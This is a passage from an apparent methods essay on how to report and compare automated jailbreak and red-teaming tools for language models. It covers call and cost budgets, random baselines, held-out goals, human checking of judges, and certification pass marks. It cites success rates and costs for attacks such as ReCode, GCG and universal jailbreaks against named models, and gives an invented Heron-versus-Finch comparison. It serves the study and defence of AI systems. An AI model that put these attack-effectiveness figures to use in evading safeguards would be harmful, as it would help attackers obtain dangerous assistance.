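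A standard should require one budget figure for access to the target, usually in calls, and another for total effort, in money or computation, with preparation reported on a separate line. A single unit is not enough because a tool can save target calls by spending far more on its own attacker model. With two units, some comparisons will have no winner because the order depends on which resource the reader has less of, and a single number would hide this.

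Every comparison also needs a random baseline, either repetition or random rewording, with the same budget of target calls as each tool. The baseline may never succeed on a well-defended model, but a result of zero is still useful because it shows that the goals are not trivially easy. One baseline serves all the tools in the comparison, so its share of the total calls falls as testers add tools.

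### Distinct failures, held-out items and logs

Counting distinct failures prevents a thousand rewordings of one prompt from being counted as a thousand discoveries. Researchers have no agreed definition of "distinct", so a standard shouldn't prescribe one for every test. It can require testers to choose a rule for what counts as distinct before they see the results, and to report a second count under a stricter or looser rule. If the two rules rank two tools in opposite orders, readers should not conclude that either tool finds more varied failures.

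Held-out targets matter at least as much as held-out goals, which show how far tuning explains a tool's success. In tests by He and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming met 72.5% of goals on the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and none on the larger. A developer who tested the tool only on the smaller model would have badly overestimated how widely it works.

Their own attack, ReCode, is a better example of how to test a new method. They built it from techniques that had done well on five targets, then also tested it on three others, including GPT-5. ReCode met 85% of goals on GPT-5 with up to 20 target calls and an average of about seven calls to an attacker model. The judge and the success threshold differed from those in the main comparison, so this rate can't be ranked against those of the other attacks.

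Outsiders can't check whether hidden goals are sensible, and some published sets have included harmless requests. An independent reviewer could read the hidden goals, and the organisers could publish them once they stop using them. ISED argues that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the items, because developers can use the released part to generate similar training examples. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot see, beginning with models that process images as well as text.

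Finally, the standard should require testers to keep raw logs, so that others can apply a new judge or recalculate the rates. However, a log of successful jailbreaks would also show attackers what works. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer who has to fix the weakness. The public version could list the verdict, cost and category of every attempt but omit the prompts. Anyone could then recalculate the rates, but only trusted readers would have the detail needed to check the judge's verdicts.

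### What carries over from ARCH-COMP

Most of ARCH-COMP's procedures would work for language models. Organisers can announce the budget cap in advance, let teams configure their own tools, run a random baseline and require evidence for every reported success. They can also list reported and confirmed successes side by side, with a dash for anything that nobody could check.

Replaying a counterexample carries over only partly to AI models. The same pedal movements should make a simulated car fail every time, apart from small numerical differences, but a prompt that worked once may have had only a 5% chance of working. Ten replays of such a prompt would produce no successful attack about 60% of the time, even though the original attack did succeed. Testers therefore need to check separately whether the original attack succeeded, which people or a second judge can decide by reading the stored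 response, and how reliably the prompt works, which replays can estimate. Replays also correct for luck, since a tool that submits only its best prompt out of hundreds will often submit one that did unusually well the first time.

Language-model testers have no equivalent of the robustness value, with its fixed threshold at zero. They also can't assume that a hosted target will stay the same, and they can't publish every counterexample as freely as engineers can publish the pedal movements that make a simulated car go too fast.

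ARCH-COMP would not meet the full specification either. It measures budgets in only one unit, doesn't count distinct failures, leaves tuning effort out of its tables, and uses public problems. Language-model testers would have to develop those parts themselves.

### An invented report on two tools

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the required fields can change a reader's conclusion. Two tools, Heron and Finch, attack the same hosted chatbot. The claim is about outsiders who can only send prompts and whose accounts the provider blocks after 20 calls per goal. An answer succeeds if it clearly tries to do what the goal describes, and a goal is met if any of the 20 answers succeeds.

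There are 200 public goals and 100 held-out goals. Every search uses all 20 calls, even after the judge accepts an answer, because a false positive would otherwise end the search too soon. People then read the accepted answers for the held-out goals.

| Field | Heron | Finch | Repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goals met with each tool's usual budget | 78% (100 calls) | 61% (10 calls) | – |
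| Public goals met within 20 calls | 47% | 63% | 12% |
| Held-out goals met within 20 calls, according to the judge | 42% | 55% | 13% |
| Held-out goals met, after human checking | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| 95% interval for the checked rate | 22% to 40% | 40% to 60% | 5% to 16% |
| Held-out goals that only this tool met | 11 | 31 | – |
| Attack techniques that worked, out of 12 defined in advance | 9 | 2 | – |
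| Success rate when testers resend the successful prompts | 40% | 85% | – |
| Cost per held-out goal | $0.75 | $0.08 | $0.06 |
| Preparation | None | 24,000 target calls | None |

A paper that gave only the first row would report that Heron leads by 17 percentage points. With 20 calls each, Finch leads by 16 points on the same goals. Both tools do worse on the held-out goals, which suggests some tuning, though those goals may also be harder. Human checking then removes 12 of Heron's 42 apparent successes but only five of Finch's 55.

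Finch's final lead is unlikely to be luck. Of the 42 held-out goals that only one tool met, Finch met 31. Equally effective tools would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.3% of the time. Finch is the more urgent threat to the company that runs the chatbot because it is cheap, works within the blocking limit and uses prompts that usually work again.

An engineer improving the chatbot might still start with Heron. Nine kinds of attack worked for Heron and only two for Finch, so blocking Finch's two kinds could stop most of its attacks while leaving many of Heron's. The engineer would learn most from running both tools, which together met 61 of the 100 held-out goals.

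A researcher who studies search algorithms could not conclude that Finch searches better, because its preparation took 24,000 target calls. That is 240 for each held-out goal, which brings its total to 260 calls per goal. Heron met 78% of the public goals with 100 calls per goal. To compare the two searches, the researcher would have to give Heron the extra calls or test Finch on a new model after a limited amount of preparation. The first row alone would have misled the company and given the engineer and the researcher too little information.

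### Ranking tools, comparing models and certifying one model

A success rate depends on both the tool and the target, and each use of a test needs to hold different things constant.

| | Ranking tools | Comparing models | Certifying one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The tool | The model | Nothing; the tester compares the result with a limit |
| What stays the same | Models, goals, judge and budget | Goals, judge and attackers' effort | The limit, which the certifier sets in advance |
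| Choice of attacks | Every tool that enters | The same wide set for each model, with equal chances to adapt | The strongest that the tester can find or build |
| Most useful result | Confirmed, distinct failures at each budget | The success rate or cost of the best attack on each model | Whether any attack exceeds the limit |

Organisers who rank tools need to test them on several targets, since a tool that leads on one may fail on another. They should also give every team the same opportunity to adapt its tool. They don't have to name a single winner, and small leads are best reported as ties.

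**Comparing models** requires deciding whether each model should face identical prompts or equal effort from attackers. The International Network makes a distinction about capability tests that is useful here. Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on what they want to learn. Identical prompts make results easy to compare but favour a developer who has trained a model to refuse those prompts. Equal effort is the better rule for claims about real attackers, who will change prompts that don't work.

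Averaging over attacks can also misrank models. Suppose model X resists nine attacks completely but fails against a tenth on 90% of goals, while model Y fails against each of the ten on 15% of goals. On average, X fails 9% of the time and Y 15%, so X looks safer. But an attacker who tries all ten will succeed on 90% of goals with X and, if the attacks succeed independently, on about 80% with Y.

A standard should also specify the unit in which effort is measured. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the gradient-based attack GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion version. For a set of fixed templates, the ratio was only 2.8. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so it needs about 14 times as much computation for each token. Much of GCG's twentyfold increase may therefore come from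 the model's size rather than its resistance to attack. The extra computation is an obstacle to someone who has to run the model, but someone who pays a provider per call may hardly notice it.

Measuring cost in money avoids this problem for hosted models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests. It reports finding one for two of the four models tested, at costs of about $58 and $278. The researchers' organisation, FAR.AI, identifies these models as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. No attack succeeded on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000.

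The gap between hundreds of dollars and $14,000 is large enough to separate the two pairs, but the order within each pair is much less certain. Because $14,000 is only a lower limit, we can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. If the $58 and $278 each came from one random search, two equally secure models would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

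**Certifying one model** involves a pass mark instead of a ranking. Demand for this is growing. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI started three schemes in October 2026, one of them for the performance of language models. Timm and colleagues also propose a pass mark, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art security, because attackers can readily get the model's help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that passes may still be insecure.

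For the most harmful goals, one confirmed success may be reason enough to refuse a certificate. For less harmful ones, the certifier can set a maximum success rate. Each risk category needs its own limit. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between categories, and FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 in its weakest area for $24. A certificate should also name the exact version of the model and lapse when the provider changes it, because even a minor update can invalidate the result.

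### Fixed standards and tuning

Developers can optimize for any published standard, for example by training a model to refuse a fixed list of prompts. ISED accepts that common reporting rules make results easier to compare, but warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming and hold back new methods.

A standard should specify what evaluators report but let the test items change. Every report would state its budget, success criteria and baseline, while the organisers would replace goals and attacks as they become outdated. Timm and colleagues plan to revise their Minimal Standard as defences improve. Testing a few models under both the old and new versions would help keep results comparable.

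Developers can also game the reporting rules, for example by choosing the two cost units that favour their tool. Competition organisers can prevent this by choosing the units in advance. In ordinary papers the authors choose everything, so this is harder to prevent. That is another reason to publish logs detailed enough for others to recalculate the costs.

### Attackers without a budget

Real attackers can keep going after a benchmark's limit of 100 calls, so a model can look safe in a test with a small budget simply because the tester stopped early.

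However, Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that attackers have finite computing power and will choose attacks that justify the resources they use. These limits vary widely between attackers. A curve of attack success against budget covers all of them up to the largest budget tested, which the report should state.

Large budgets are also more realistic for testers than they may seem. NIST and its partners analysed a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 models, or roughly 19,000 attempts per model. He and colleagues allowed each attack up to 100 calls for each of 200 goals, or 20,000 calls per model. The numbers are similar, but a test that gives one program 20,000 calls doesn't replace a public competition of the same size, because the competitors could invent new approaches and concentrate on whatever seemed promising.

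### The cost for small groups

A standard that only large companies could afford would leave them to examine their own products. The minimum described here need not be that expensive. In the invented example, testing both tools and the baseline on the held-out goals takes 6,000 target calls and costs $89. Having people read about 200 accepted answers, at a minute each, would add three to four hours.

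Some attacks take much longer. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG ten times on each model, at three to ten hours per run, for a total of 30 to 100 hours per model. Labelling can take even more time if every combination of tool and target needs its own sample. The International Network considers it an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice.

Small groups can keep costs down by making narrower claims. A team that can afford to test only one target can report results for that target without ranking the tools in general. If it can't measure the judge's errors, it can enter "not measured", which is much better than omitting the field. Certifiers and companies that use test results to market a product should have to complete every field, since others will rely on their conclusions. This fits ISED's view that disclosure should be proportionate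 to a system's risk and potential impact. Groups that only want to show that a model can fail in some way need to report just a confirmed example and the settings that produced it.

### When a test finds nothing

Adversarial testing can reveal flaws in a model, but no amount of it can prove that the model has none, and nobody has a practical equivalent of formal verification for large language models.

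A test in which every attempt fails can set an upper limit on how often that kind of attempt succeeds. If 299 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for such attempts is below 1%. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in a row. Even then, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a true rate just below 0.1% has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, so a new kind of attack may succeed on the first try.

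An attack success rate of zero can mean that the model is secure or that the test was weak. To tell which, testers can run a positive control, which means using the same tool, with the same budget, on a model they know to be vulnerable. A developer could, for example, restore ten weaknesses that earlier versions of the model had, then see how many the tool finds. If it finds nine, its failure to break the current version is fairly good evidence that similar weaknesses are absent. If it finds only one, that failure means very little. The old weaknesses may be easier to find than any that remain, so finding nine of the ten doesn't guarantee that the tool would find 90% of the remaining ones.
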